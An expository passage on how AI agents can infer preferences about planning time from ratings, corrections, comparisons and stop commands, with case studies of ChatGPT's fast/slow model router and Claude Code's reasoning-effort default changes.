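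This happened because TAMER treats each reward as a sample of how much the trainer approves. If the robot predicts 4 points for staying and 2 for driving, a single reward of 1 for staying may pull that prediction below 2. With COACH, any reward for staying makes staying more likely. But the trainer in these tests was one of the researchers who had designed COACH and knew what kind of feedback it needed, so the tests don't show how well COACH would work with ordinary users.

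In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) later found that COACH could learn suboptimal behaviour under three kinds of trainer feedback: on whether the action was the right one, on its immediate reward, and on its advantage. They proved that a modified version, E-COACH, converges for all three.

The trainer's assumed reaction time also needs adjusting. MacGlashan and colleagues linked feedback to what the robot had done 0.2 seconds earlier. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which adapted COACH to deep neural networks, reports that a delay of just over a second worked for its task and trainers.

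None of these agents could choose how long to plan, so they provide no evidence of how trainers would judge a pause. If people judge pauses as they judged the dog, a recipient who is used to two-minute waits will praise the robot for a one-minute wait. An agent that treats this praise as approval of one-minute waits may not try shorter ones, even if ten seconds would be enough. If it instead treats the praise as a comparison with its recent behaviour, it would shift towards shorter waits, and should expect complaints about one-minute waits once the recipient is used to shorter ones.

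## Reading a rating, a correction or a stop command

To interpret a recipient's praise for a one-minute wait, an agent has to know what the recipient was comparing the wait with. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) models every piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options. The agent learns from the options the recipient passed up as well as from the one they chose.

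### One formula for many kinds of feedback

The model assumes that people tend to choose the option that is worth most to them, but sometimes choose another. The probability that a person chooses option c is

exp(β × r(c)) / Σ exp(β × r(option))

where r(c) is the value of option c to the person and the sum runs over all the options. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Suppose a recipient compares two deliveries, and one is worth 1 unit more to them. If β is 0, they choose at random. If β is 1, they pick the better delivery 73% of the time, and if β is 3, 95% of the time. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula for a person who settles for options that are good enough. It assumes how far the person's choices fall short of the best on average, and nothing else about how they choose.

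The agent infers the person's preferences from their choice. For each set of preferences the person might have, it multiplies the probability it gave those preferences beforehand by the probability that someone with them would make this choice. It then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

To apply the formula, a designer has to decide which options the person had and what robot behaviour each option stands for.

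| Feedback | The person's options | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two behaviours shown | The behaviours themselves |
| Demonstration | Every behaviour the person could have shown | The behaviours themselves |
| Correction | Every push the person could have given the robot | The robot's path, bent smoothly to fit the push |
| Reward or punishment | +1 or −1 | What the robot did, or what the person expected it to do |
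| Switching off | Press the switch or leave it alone | The path so far followed by standing still, or the whole path |

The entry for punishment is based on MacGlashan and colleagues' finding that people judged a virtual dog against its earlier behaviour. That finding also determines how to read the praise for the one-minute wait. If the recipient expected two minutes, the praise shows only that they prefer one minute to two.

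Star ratings take an extra step to interpret. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the person forms a rough impression of how good the behaviour was, and that each rating covers a range of impressions. The ranges can differ in width, so going from two stars to three may reflect a larger improvement than going from three to four.

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) introduced the idea of treating the off switch as a choice. In it, a robot can act without asking, switch itself off, or let a person decide whether to switch it off. If the robot is unsure what the person wants and the person is reasonably rational, the robot has a reason to leave the switch working. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) extends the game to people with noisy judgement, who may switch off a robot that is doing something useful.

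People rarely see a list of their options, so the designer may get the list wrong. If the caretaker doesn't know the robot has an off switch, the robot can't infer anything from the caretaker not pressing it.

### The channel the person did not use

A person who can give feedback in several ways must choose which to use. Jeon and colleagues tested whether a robot could learn from this choice as well as from the feedback itself. They simulated a robot crossing a grid, part of it covered in lava, to reach a goal. The robot had to learn how much reaching the goal mattered and how bad touching the lava was. A simulated person could correct the robot's path or switch it off, which stopped it where it was.

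The researchers varied three things. The first was the position of the lava. In one layout every possible correction led through it, so switching off was best, while in the other a correction was best. The second was how reliably the person chose the better channel, which they measured with a separate number, β₀. The third was whether the robot learned only from the feedback it received or also considered the channel the person had left unused.

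In the first layout, the robot that considered the unused channel became more confident that lava was bad, because the person had given up on the goal rather than send the robot through the lava. In the second layout, the person could have switched the robot off but made the effort to correct it, which showed that reaching the goal was important.

Jeon and colleagues then tested each robot on new grids and measured its regret, the reward it lost by acting on what it had learned instead of on the true reward. The robot that considered the unused channel had lower regret, and its advantage grew as β₀ rose. When the person chose the channel at random, the two robots did equally well.

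In these tests, the robot knew the value of β₀. When the researchers gave it wrong values in another test, its beliefs hardly changed as long as the person was at least moderately reliable at choosing channels. But when the person chose at random and the robot assumed otherwise, its beliefs were very inaccurate and its regret was high. Jeon and colleagues conclude that it is safer to ignore the choice of channel if the person seems bad at making it.

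People may also choose a channel because it is easier to use. A caretaker with a mop in one hand can hit the off switch but can't steer the robot around a corner. Jeon and colleagues point out that the model can be extended to include the person's effort, but the robot then has to estimate how much effort each channel takes.

### A button that stops the agent thinking

The same formula can describe a button that makes an agent stop thinking and answer at once, like "Answer now" in ChatGPT. Pressing it directly sets the planning budget for the current answer, and the agent could also treat the press as evidence about how long to think next time. Jeon and colleagues didn't discuss such a button, and the numbers in this example are invented.

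Suppose more thought would improve the answer by 2 units. Waiting for it costs a hurried user 3 units and a patient user 0.5. If an immediate answer counts as 0, waiting is worth 2 − 3 = −1 to the hurried user and 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 to the patient one. If β is 1, the probability of a press is

- hurried user: exp(0) / (exp(0) + exp(−1)) = 0.73
- patient user: exp(0) / (exp(0) + exp(1.5)) = 0.18

If the agent initially considered the two kinds of user equally likely, a press raises the probability that this user is hurried to 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.18), or 80%.

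This is enough to change what the agent should do on a similar question. At a probability of 60%, the expected loss from waiting is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 2, which equals the value of the extra thought. The agent should therefore think if the probability is below 60% and answer at once if it is above.

The calculation assumes that users know what more thought would achieve. If they wrongly believe that it would achieve nothing, waiting seems worth −3 to a hurried user and −0.5 to a patient one, so even patient users usually press the button.

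| | User knows what more thought is worth | User thinks it is worth nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Hurried user presses | 73% | 95% |
| Patient user presses | 18% | 62% |
| Correct probability of "hurried" after one press | 80% | 60% |
| Correct probability of "hurried" after two presses | 94% | 70% |

An agent that assumes the user is informed will use the figures in the first column even when the second column applies, so it treats a press as stronger evidence of hurry than it is. After one press, it is 80% sure that the user is hurried and cuts its thinking. The correct figure is close to 60%, where thinking first and answering immediately are about equally good. A second press on a similar question makes the agent more confident without correcting the mistake.

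The agent can also infer too much from a press if it overestimates β. With an informed user, one press makes "hurried" 66% likely if β is 0.5 and 95% likely if β is 2.

### What people mean when they interrupt

Many interruptions have nothing to do with waiting. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's model Claude to classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions of the coding agent Claude Code. Users most often interrupted to provide missing technical context or corrections (32%). Only 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, hanging or excessive. In 7%, users had received enough help to continue alone, in another 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5% they changed the requirements. An agent that took every interruption as a complaint about time would misread at least half of them.

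Suppose that both kinds of user in the stop-button example interrupt 30% of the time for a reason unrelated to the wait, and otherwise behave as before. If an informed user presses the button, the probability that they are hurried is then only 65%, instead of 80%.

People often react when a robot stops moving. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) reports that novices stepped in when a robot stopped or failed to make progress. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot on three tasks and also tended to intervene when it stalled. A robot that has paused to plan looks much like one that is stuck, so people will probably interrupt some useful pauses.

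The timing of an interruption may be more informative than the fact that it happened. In the model by Baur and colleagues, the chance that a person stops the agent grows as its mistakes add up, though older mistakes may count for less. If a pause adds the same amount of annoyance every minute, and the chance of a stop is 10% in the first minute, it rises to about 41% in the fifth. A user who stops the agent after 20 seconds is therefore probably less patient than one who stops it after five minutes. But people also follow their own rules, such as the participant in the study of operator expertise who gave the robot some time to solve a problem before stepping in.

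Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, studied the timing of real corrections using data from 120 people who watched a robot arm put shapes into holes and could push it at any time. The researchers trained one model on seven features of the arm's motion, such as whether it was heading straight for the hole, and another only on the efficiency of its path. The first model was better at predicting whether people would intervene, and usually better at predicting when. So a robot that assumes every correction is a response to inefficiency will misread some of them, although efficiency is only one part of how someone may value a path.

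The timing of a push helped to identify the person's goal when the push had only just begun. It added nothing once the push was over, because people usually let go of the robot arm very close to the goal. A stop command doesn't indicate a goal this way, so its timing may matter more. Many people waited until the arm had nearly finished before correcting it, so a robot shouldn't treat their earlier silence as approval.

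The button may save very little time, contrary to what the user or the designer expects. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) interrupted language models while they worked on mathematics and programming problems. Accuracy generally improved the longer a model had reasoned before it had to answer. But when stopped early, some models continued reasoning inside the answer, which could make it up to ten times longer.

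Wu and colleagues also asked the models to hurry without forcing them to stop. The models generally produced less text, but on harder problems some stopped reasoning immediately and answered wrongly. These early stops accounted for over 90% of the new errors when the request came 30% of the way through the reasoning. The main tests used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because the commercial models couldn't be interrupted this way.

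### What each channel can reveal about planning time

| Channel | What it can reveal about planning time | Cost to the person | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | Whether the result was worth the wait | A few seconds | A low score may be due to the result or the wait |
| Comparison | Whether a better answer is worth a longer wait | Reading or watching two results | The person may not experience both waits |
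| Correction | Which action was wrong, and sometimes that a pause was too long | Attention, skill and often physical effort | The correction may be worse than the robot's own action |
| Demonstration | How quickly a person would do the task | The most time and skill | A person may need less planning than the agent |
| Stop command | That more waiting seemed worse than stopping | One press, but someone has to be watching | The person may be mistaken about the value of more thought, or have another reason |

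Comparisons can correct the main mistake in the stop-button example. If the agent shows the user a quick answer and a slower, better one, the user chooses between the same two options as before, but can now see what the extra thought achieved. A hurried user still prefers the quick answer 73% of the time, and a patient user prefers it 18% of the time, so the agent can correctly conclude that a user who picks the quick answer is 80% likely to be hurried. However, the agent has to produce both answers, and the user has to read both. If the answers appear together, the user has to imagine the wait instead of sitting through it.

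A thumbs-down is harder to interpret. Suppose users compare the agent's answer with the one they expected it to give immediately. A hurried user gives a thumbs-down to a good but slow answer 73% of the time, and a patient user gives one 62% of the time when the extra thought achieved nothing. The hurried user wants the agent to spend less time planning in general, while the patient user may only want it to recognise questions on which more thought is useless. The agent can't tell which user it has from the thumbs-down alone.

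Ratings are easy to give. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes yes-or-no ratings as quick and undemanding, but notes that a robot needs more of them because each carries little information. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated short clips of simulated behaviour and generally didn't find it difficult. But some used certain ratings only once, and the raters often gave different ratings to clips with similar task scores. They may have cared about something the score didn't measure.

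Corrections take more effort and are not always right. In *Q-OIL*, the person's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. An agent that copied every correction would often replace a good action with a worse one, so the paper recommends treating corrections as soft guidance.

### Combining several kinds of feedback

Because the model uses the same formula for every channel, an agent can combine different kinds of feedback by multiplying their probabilities. This assumes that each piece of feedback depends only on the person's preferences and not on the other feedback, which is doubtful when one person chooses between several channels. Combining feedback can still help clarify what a person meant. If a user presses the stop button and then repeats the question with a longer thinking time, they probably weren't in a hurry and had underestimated what more thought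 would achieve.

An agent can also choose which kind of feedback to ask for. In simulations by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were most useful at first, when the robot knew little, and comparisons were better later for fine-tuning. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that the best choice also depends on β. Demonstrations are more informative if the person is highly rational, and comparisons are more informative if the person makes more mistakes. The method in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) also accounts for how much effort each kind of feedback takes and how likely the person is to reply.

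*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared how far different kinds of feedback narrowed down what a simulated, perfectly rational teacher might want. With five pieces of feedback, demonstrations narrowed it down most and emergency stops least. A demonstration shows that one path is at least as good as every alternative from the same starting point, while a stop only compares halting with continuing on the same path. With unlimited feedback, comparisons did best because they can cover any two paths.

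In one of their tests, a robot had to avoid lava and the researchers chose the feedback at random. Stops did better than comparisons because they came just before the robot entered the lava, the event that mattered most, while two random paths rarely differed in whether they touched it. A stop button might similarly be useful for learning about planning time, since people who dislike waiting will press it during long waits.

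Earlier attempts to combine feedback had mixed results. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, simulated six kinds of feedback and trained a separate reward model on each. Averaging the six models' predictions worked as well as the best single kind of feedback in one simulated running task, but no better than a single kind did on average in a walking task.

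Baur and colleagues instead learned one reward from comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops together. They scored the resulting agents on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is roughly what an agent achieves when it trains on the true reward. Combining all four kinds of feedback was best or nearly best in four of six tasks, but in a lunar landing task it scored 93.5, against 115.7 for demonstrations alone. The agents trained on the combination also received more feedback in total. When they held the total constant, one informative kind of feedback often beat a mixture of all four in the simple grid tasks.

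Combining feedback channels partly protected agents that misread one of them. Baur and colleagues tested this by making the feedback noisier than the agent assumed, or by changing how readily the simulated person stopped the agent. In two grid tasks, agents that used all four channels kept at least 90% of their performance when they misread the comparisons, ratings or stops, but only 38% to 50% when they misread the demonstrations. This is encouraging for stop buttons, which are easy to misread, but the simulated people made only the kinds of mistakes the researchers had programmed.

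More feedback can't reveal a person's preference about a behaviour that the agent never varies. Larian and colleagues proved that even unlimited feedback in one environment may leave part of a person's preferences unknown if the possible behaviours there don't differ in the relevant way. If a robot pauses for exactly two minutes before every delivery, comparing its deliveries won't show how much the recipient minds the pause. To find out, the robot has to try pauses of different lengths, or someone has to be able to cut one short.

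## ChatGPT's router between fast and slow models

ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, varies how long it thinks, so its users can react to the difference. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it added a router, a program that sent each request either to a fast model or to a slower reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers. Until then, users had chosen from a long menu of models. Goldman (2025) reported in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, called this menu a "very confusing mess".

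According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), the router chose a model based on the type of conversation, the complexity of the request, whether it needed tools, and whether the user had asked for more thought, for example by typing "think hard about this". Paying subscribers could also select the slow model themselves.

### Three signals and one threshold

OpenAI said it continually trained the router on three signals: when users switched models, how often people preferred each response, and measured correctness. It didn't publish how it combined them. In a simple model, the router estimates how much a request would gain from thinking and uses the slow model if the estimate is above a threshold, so lowering the threshold sends more requests to the slow model.

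If a subscriber distrusts a fast answer to a tax question and asks the slow model instead, that suggests the threshold was too high for tax questions. If another subscriber gets tired of waiting for the slow model to write a recipe and switches to the fast one, the threshold may be too low for recipes. But users won't switch when a wrong answer sounds right to them, and at launch, free users had no menu for switching models. Subscribers might also have switched because they preferred the other model's tone, or avoided switching because they had a limited number of slow answers.

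A preference rate is the share of people who choose one response over another. If 70% of people prefer the slow model's answers to legal questions, but only 50% prefer its birthday rhymes, the router should use the slow model for the legal questions. If OpenAI asks people to compare two finished answers, their choices won't reflect the wait, but if it asks for ratings, those may reflect both the wait and the answer. With either method, people may prefer a well-written answer that is wrong.

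Measured correctness avoids that problem, but it needs questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems, so it doesn't help with requests like how to word an apology. It also leaves out waiting time. If the fast model is right 90% of the time and the slow one 91%, correctness alone favours the slow model, even if it takes two minutes longer.

The feedback trained the router, which changed which requests ChatGPT answered immediately and which it thought about first. The feedback didn't shift time from planning to learning, because the models' parameters stayed fixed while they answered.

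### Complaints in the first week

Altman wrote that the router was out of action for much of its first day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" (post reproduced in Willison, 2025). He also said that OpenAI was changing the router's "decision boundary" and promised to show users which model was answering. Anyone who switched to the slow model that day may have been reacting to the breakdown, so their feedback was a poor guide to where to set the threshold.

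Even when the router worked, some users found it opaque and unreliable, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*. Some suspected that OpenAI was using it to send expensive requests to cheaper models, and OpenAI at first sharply reduced paying customers' allowance of reasoning requests. Some of the anger was about OpenAI removing GPT-4o rather than about thinking time. Goldman reported that some people had treated this older model as a friend, therapist or romantic partner.

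On 10 August, Altman reported that the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%. Among subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan, it had risen from 7% to 24%. Willison remarked on how few people had used the old menu to choose a reasoning model. The router evidently reached many people who would never have opened the menu. But a user with one slow answer in a day counts the same as a user with fifty, so the figures don't measure what share of requests went to the slow model. They also don't measure whether the extra thinking improved the answers.

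Two days later, OpenAI let users choose Fast, Thinking or Auto, which kept the router. It also raised the limit for Plus subscribers to 3,000 messages a week with the slow model, and brought GPT-4o back for paying users. Altman expected most people to want Auto. Fast and Thinking let users set thinking time directly, without waiting for the router to learn from their complaints. However, users with the strongest preferences could now leave Auto, and would then stop correcting its individual choices.

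Some people who had chosen the slow model also found it too slow. On 17 September, OpenAI added a control for how long GPT-5 Thinking thought, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. The new default, Standard, was shorter than the previous default for Plus subscribers, which remained available as Extended.

### Why free users lost the router

On 11 December 2025, OpenAI removed the router for free users and for subscribers to Go, its cheapest paid plan. After that, they got the fast model GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected Thinking from a menu. Plus and Pro subscribers kept automatic switching.

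OpenAI wrote that it made the change "to maximize choice", which is odd because free users could already select Thinking and the change removed the automatic option. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* reports that the company gave WIRED a clearer reason: feedback showed that free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience. OpenAI said it might bring the router back for free users once the technology improved.

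An anonymous source familiar with the matter gave WIRED a different account, saying that the router had reduced the number of daily ChatGPT users because reasoning models could take minutes to answer. Failing to return is implicit feedback, but it is very ambiguous, because a person may stay away due to the wait, the model's tone or a rival product.

The effect is at least plausible. Suppose 7% of free users get a slow answer on a given day, and a tenth of them stay away the next day because of it. The number of daily free users would then fall by 0.7%, which a company with hundreds of millions of users would notice. (The one-tenth is invented.)

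Slow models also cost more to run. The Decoder named this as another factor, and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* presented it as the main reason. The jump from under 1% to 7% gave OpenAI a motive to save money, but it doesn't prove that the company acted for that reason. OpenAI kept the router for Plus and Pro subscribers, which fits the cost explanation because their fees help pay for slow answers. These subscribers may also ask harder questions and be more willing to wait.

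The three explanations can all be true. If free users disliked waiting for slow answers, OpenAI was paying extra for answers that drove them away. None of the explanations depends on whether the slow answers were more often correct.

Withdrawing the router probably reduced how much reasoning ChatGPT did for free users by far more than one would guess from the number of complaints. Before the router was introduced, fewer than 1 in 100 free users used a reasoning model on a given day. Many people don't know that ChatGPT has different models, and those who do may not know which suits their question. A free user who never selected Thinking might have been content with fast answers or unaware of the alternative.

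### "Answer now"

By the time of the withdrawal, OpenAI had also added the "Answer now" button, which cuts the model's thinking short. The button can help if the router sends an easy question to the slow model by mistake, since a user who asks how long to boil an egg loses little by pressing it. The Decoder therefore went too far in arguing that the button makes sense only as a way to raise engagement figures, and that anyone who wants a good answer should ignore it.

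But the user has to decide without knowing how much another minute of thinking would improve the answer. Judging by the interruption experiments of Wu and colleagues, pressing the button on a hard question probably makes a mistake more likely.

The button also makes it easier to complain about too much thinking than about too little. A user can cut short a long wait with one press, but to correct a hasty answer they have to read it, suspect that it is wrong, and ask again with the slow model. So OpenAI will receive more complaints about slowness even if the router makes both errors equally often. The company hasn't said whether it trained the router on these presses. If it did, it would have needed to correct for this imbalance.

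Another feature made some interruptions easier to interpret. From 5 November 2025, users could add information to a long-running request without restarting it. OpenAI gave the example of someone who asks for help choosing a bookshelf and then remembers that they can't drill into the wall. They can add this detail while the model is working, so OpenAI doesn't have to guess whether they interrupted out of impatience.

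### Users in distress

OpenAI had also used the router for safety. If a conversation showed signs of acute distress, the router sent it to a reasoning model, even if the user hadn't asked for more thought. The Decoder pointed out that free users lost this protection in December. OpenAI replied that GPT-5.2 Instant scored better on safety benchmarks.

However, the router had already stopped giving these users more thinking time. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, on 3 October the company updated GPT-5 Instant with guidance from mental health experts and found that it handled such conversations as well as the slow model. The router then began sending these conversations to GPT-5 Instant so that people would get help sooner. When a newer fast model became the default for free users in December, they therefore lost a special route to another fast model. Whether this left them worse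 off depends on how well the newer model responds to distress, and the public evidence on that is OpenAI's own testing.

OpenAI was right not to leave this decision to user preferences. Someone in distress may like a quick, soothing reply that doesn't help them. If a good reply persuades them to close ChatGPT and call a friend, they may count as a lost user that evening. The October change also shows that more thinking isn't always better, since a person in a crisis gains nothing from waiting if a fast model responds equally well.

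### How ChatGPT chose thinking time in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI gradually let users choose how long ChatGPT thinks, while continuing to adjust the thinking time behind each setting. On 10 January, it shortened the Standard and Light settings because it had observed that users "prefer faster responses". It also shortened Extended by accident, and didn't restore it until 4 February. Users can control thinking time directly only if each setting keeps its meaning, and for 25 days people who had chosen Extended got less thinking than before under the same label.

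The main changes to the controls came later in the year.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Plans |
|---|---|---|
| 17 March | Automatic switching moves from the main menu to a "Configure" menu | Plus, Pro and workplace plans |
| 10 June | Users choose Instant, Medium or High, with longer options on Pro | Plus and Pro |
| 6 August | A slider sets the amount of thinking; a Think button follows a week later for those without the slider | Slider: Plus and Pro; button: free and Go |
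| 14 September | Automatic switching ends, except for safety | Plus and Pro |
| 7 October | GPT-6 can start answering while it is still thinking | Paid plans first, then free and Go |

OpenAI gave no reason for ending automatic switching in September. Cost may again have played a part. In June, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, automatic switches to Thinking didn't count towards a subscriber's limit on manual use. The router could therefore give subscribers extra thinking at OpenAI's expense.

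By October, asking ChatGPT to "think harder" no longer switched it to a higher thinking level on Plus and Pro, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. When GPT-5 launched, a similar phrase had reliably triggered the reasoning model. A user who still types it may wrongly assume that ChatGPT has thought longer about the answer.

Some workplace customers kept a form of automatic thinking. In late November, OpenAI still offered Business customers a "Higher intelligence" setting, which controlled whether ChatGPT could think for longer while Instant was selected. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits* warned that the longer thinking might use up their reasoning allowance. But in Enterprise and Edu workspaces, Instant no longer switched to a higher level, except in those set up for specialised medical routing, according to *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits*.

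When OpenAI launched the router, it planned to combine the fast and slow models into one. By October 2026, a single model, GPT-6 Sol, covered every level from Instant to Extra High for paying users who selected GPT-6, which should make their choice of level easier to interpret. OpenAI wrote in *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* that higher effort should feel like extra time, not like a different model with its own style. If OpenAI achieves this, a user who moves the slider up probably wants more thought and not just a different tone.

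Since the October update, GPT-6 can also start answering before it finishes thinking, so users can read the first part while it continues. This may make long thinking more acceptable without shortening it, but users who leave after the first part may miss a later correction.

### Did users correct the router or misjudge it?

One reading of this history is that the router made ChatGPT think too much and users corrected it. Many requests are simple, and a person who wants a recipe may reasonably prefer a good answer now to a slightly better one in two minutes. At launch, OpenAI had to guess when to switch to a slower model, because only users could tell it how much they minded waiting. Even people who had chosen GPT-5 Thinking asked for shorter waits. The fast models were also improving, which reduced the benefit of switching. In November 2025, GPT-5.1 Instant gained the ability to reason briefly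 about harder questions.

Users may instead have judged speed because they couldn't judge correctness. A person who asks about an unfamiliar tax rule can notice a two-minute wait but usually can't tell whether the answer is right. The Decoder argued that people have learned to expect faster technology to be better, and that OpenAI should have taught them otherwise. A rater's dislike of waiting can make too small a planning budget look best, as in the invented ratings of the game-playing program.

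People who were better able to judge the answers seem to have valued longer thinking more. When GPT-5 launched, OpenAI reported that, on more than 1,000 difficult work-related requests, outside experts preferred GPT-5 Pro, which thinks for longer, to GPT-5 Thinking 67.8% of the time, and that Pro made 22% fewer major errors. Programmers, who can often test an answer by running the code, complained that Claude Code thought too little. But the experts compared two slow models, and the requests were probably harder than most free users' questions.

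Whether users notice mistakes strongly affects which model they switch to. Suppose, for illustration, that the fast model gets 200 of 1,000 questions wrong, while the slow model gets 100 wrong but takes a minute longer each time. If 5% of users lose patience with the slow model, they switch to the fast one 50 times. How often users switch to the slow model depends on how many of the fast model's 200 mistakes they notice.

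| Mistakes that users recognise | Switches to the slow model | Switches to the fast model | Effect on a router trained only on switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 50 | Less thinking |
| 25% | 50 | 50 | No change |
| 50% | 100 | 50 | More thinking |

The slow model prevents 100 mistakes but adds 1,000 minutes of waiting, or ten minutes for each mistake prevented. That wait is worthwhile for questions about drug doses but not for a pub quiz. But if users recognise mistakes and lose patience at the same rates in both cases, the router will receive the same feedback about both. If users recognise 10% of mistakes, the router will learn to use the slow model less for questions about drug doses as well.

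Both readings are probably right for different requests. Users can judge well whether a recipe was worth the wait, but not whether an answer about an unfamiliar tax rule was correct. OpenAI measured correctness to train the router, so it could have compared the fast and slow models on the kinds of questions free users asked, and kept automatic thinking where the fast model made many more mistakes. In its release notes, OpenAI doesn't mention such a comparison or report whether free users got more wrong answers after December 2025.

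## Claude Code's default reasoning effort

On 4 March 2026, Anthropic made its coding agent, Claude Code, think less by default because some users found it too slow. Other users then complained that its work had got worse, and on 7 April Anthropic began to restore the old default. These changes affected how much Claude Code planned and checked its work, but not what it learned.

### What the effort setting controls

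Reasoning effort has up to five levels, depending on the model: low, medium, high, xhigh (extra high) and max. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Effort*, the level influences everything the model generates, including its reasoning, replies and tool calls. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (2026) explains that the level also governs how many files Claude reads, how much it verifies, and how far it pursues a task before returning to the user. Claude Code sends the level to the model with each request, and the model has learned in training how to behave at each level.

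A level is therefore looser than the planning budgets of the game-playing programs, which fixed an exact number of traces per move. In adaptive thinking, the model decides at each step whether to reason and for how long. Even at low effort, it reasons about hard problems, though less than at high effort. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code and posts on the forum Hacker News as bcherny, wrote that adaptive thinking became the default on 9 February with the model Opus 4.6. Earlier models had used a fixed budget.

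### From high to medium and back

Opus 4.6 started at high effort. Some users reported that it occasionally thought for so long that Claude Code seemed to have frozen, and that it used up too much of their allowance. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, medium effort showed slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks in internal tests. Medium also avoided the occasional very long waits and made users' allowances last longer.

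Claude Code showed users a message about the new default and let them opt out. The release note, preserved in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.68*, called medium effort "the sweet spot between speed and thoroughness" for Max and Team subscribers. The release also brought back "ultrathink", a word users could type to get high effort for a single turn.

Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic responded by showing the current effort level at startup and adding a selector to the interface, but most users stayed on medium. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April, after users said they would rather start with higher intelligence and choose lower effort for simple tasks.

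The reversal happened in stages. According to Anthropic's release notes for that week (2026), high became the default for Team and Enterprise customers and for people who used Claude Code through an API key or a cloud platform. Pro and Max subscribers who used Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 didn't get it until the week of 20 April, according to later Anthropic notes.

### What it means to keep a default

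Some of the many users who stayed on medium didn't know about the change, so Anthropic couldn't assume they had stayed because they liked it. One person who replied to Cherny noticed the change only when the quality of the output collapsed, and estimated that they had lost a day of work.

The number of people on the default is weak evidence of what users prefer. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 users would prefer high effort and 400 would prefer medium, but only a tenth of each group ever changes the setting. At least 900 would stay on the default, whichever of the two it was.

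| Default | Users who keep it | Users who change it |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 940 | 60, to high |
| High | 960 | 40, to medium |

Whichever default Anthropic chooses, at least 94% of users keep it. The share who switch from medium to high is also hard to interpret, because it depends on both how many users prefer high and how many of those act on their preference. If 6% switch, it could be that 60% want high effort and a tenth of them act, or that only 6% want it and all of them act.

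Anthropic could separate the two by giving some new users medium and others high, at random. The share who leave high would then be a × (1 − f), so

f = share leaving medium / (share leaving medium + share leaving high)

In the example, this gives 6 / (6 + 4), or 60%. The calculation assumes that both groups are equally likely to act. They may not be if, as with ChatGPT, users notice waits more easily than mistakes.

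When Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on 16 April, it set the default effort level to xhigh and moved existing users who had never chosen a level to the new default, according to its *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code*. Users who had been on medium only because it was the default could therefore move up two levels without choosing to.

Even people who try several effort levels may learn little if they test them on easy tasks. Saxton (2026), in *Effort is not a difficulty setting*, ran one model three times each at low, medium and high effort on two small tasks: a piece of code with eight planted faults, and ten mathematics and counting problems. Every run got full marks, but high effort took roughly 50% longer than low effort on the code and roughly 33% longer on the problems. A user who saw these results would sensibly choose low effort, and might not discover its weaknesses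 until a harder job went wrong.

Anthropic could at least learn from written complaints that users wanted better work and would wait longer for it. But the complaints came from people who cared enough to write, and by the end of March many of those people had a different problem.

### Different faults, similar complaints

Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation, so the reasons for its changes are available on later turns. On 26 March, Anthropic introduced a feature to make sessions cheaper to resume by deleting old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. A bug made Claude Code delete it on every turn for the rest of the session, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach.

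Opus 4.7 tended to be wordy, so on 16 April Anthropic added length limits to the system prompt, the standing instructions that Claude Code sends to the model. Claude was to write no more than 25 words between tool calls, and no more than 100 in a final reply unless the task required more detail.

| Change | In effect | What users noticed | How Anthropic isolated the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium effort | 4 March to 7 April, longer for Pro and Max | Claude Code seemed less intelligent | It had made the change deliberately and tested it beforehand |
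| Repeated deletion of reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tools, allowances that ran out quickly | It took over a week to find and confirm the bug |
| Limits on reply length | 16 to 20 April | Worse code | It removed lines from the system prompt and measured the effect of each |

A user who reported only that Claude had become worse could have had any of these problems, or more than one. As with the two lost Wumpus games, the same complaint needed different fixes depending on the cause. Higher effort would correct the first problem, but with the deletion bug it would only make Claude produce more reasoning for Claude Code to delete.

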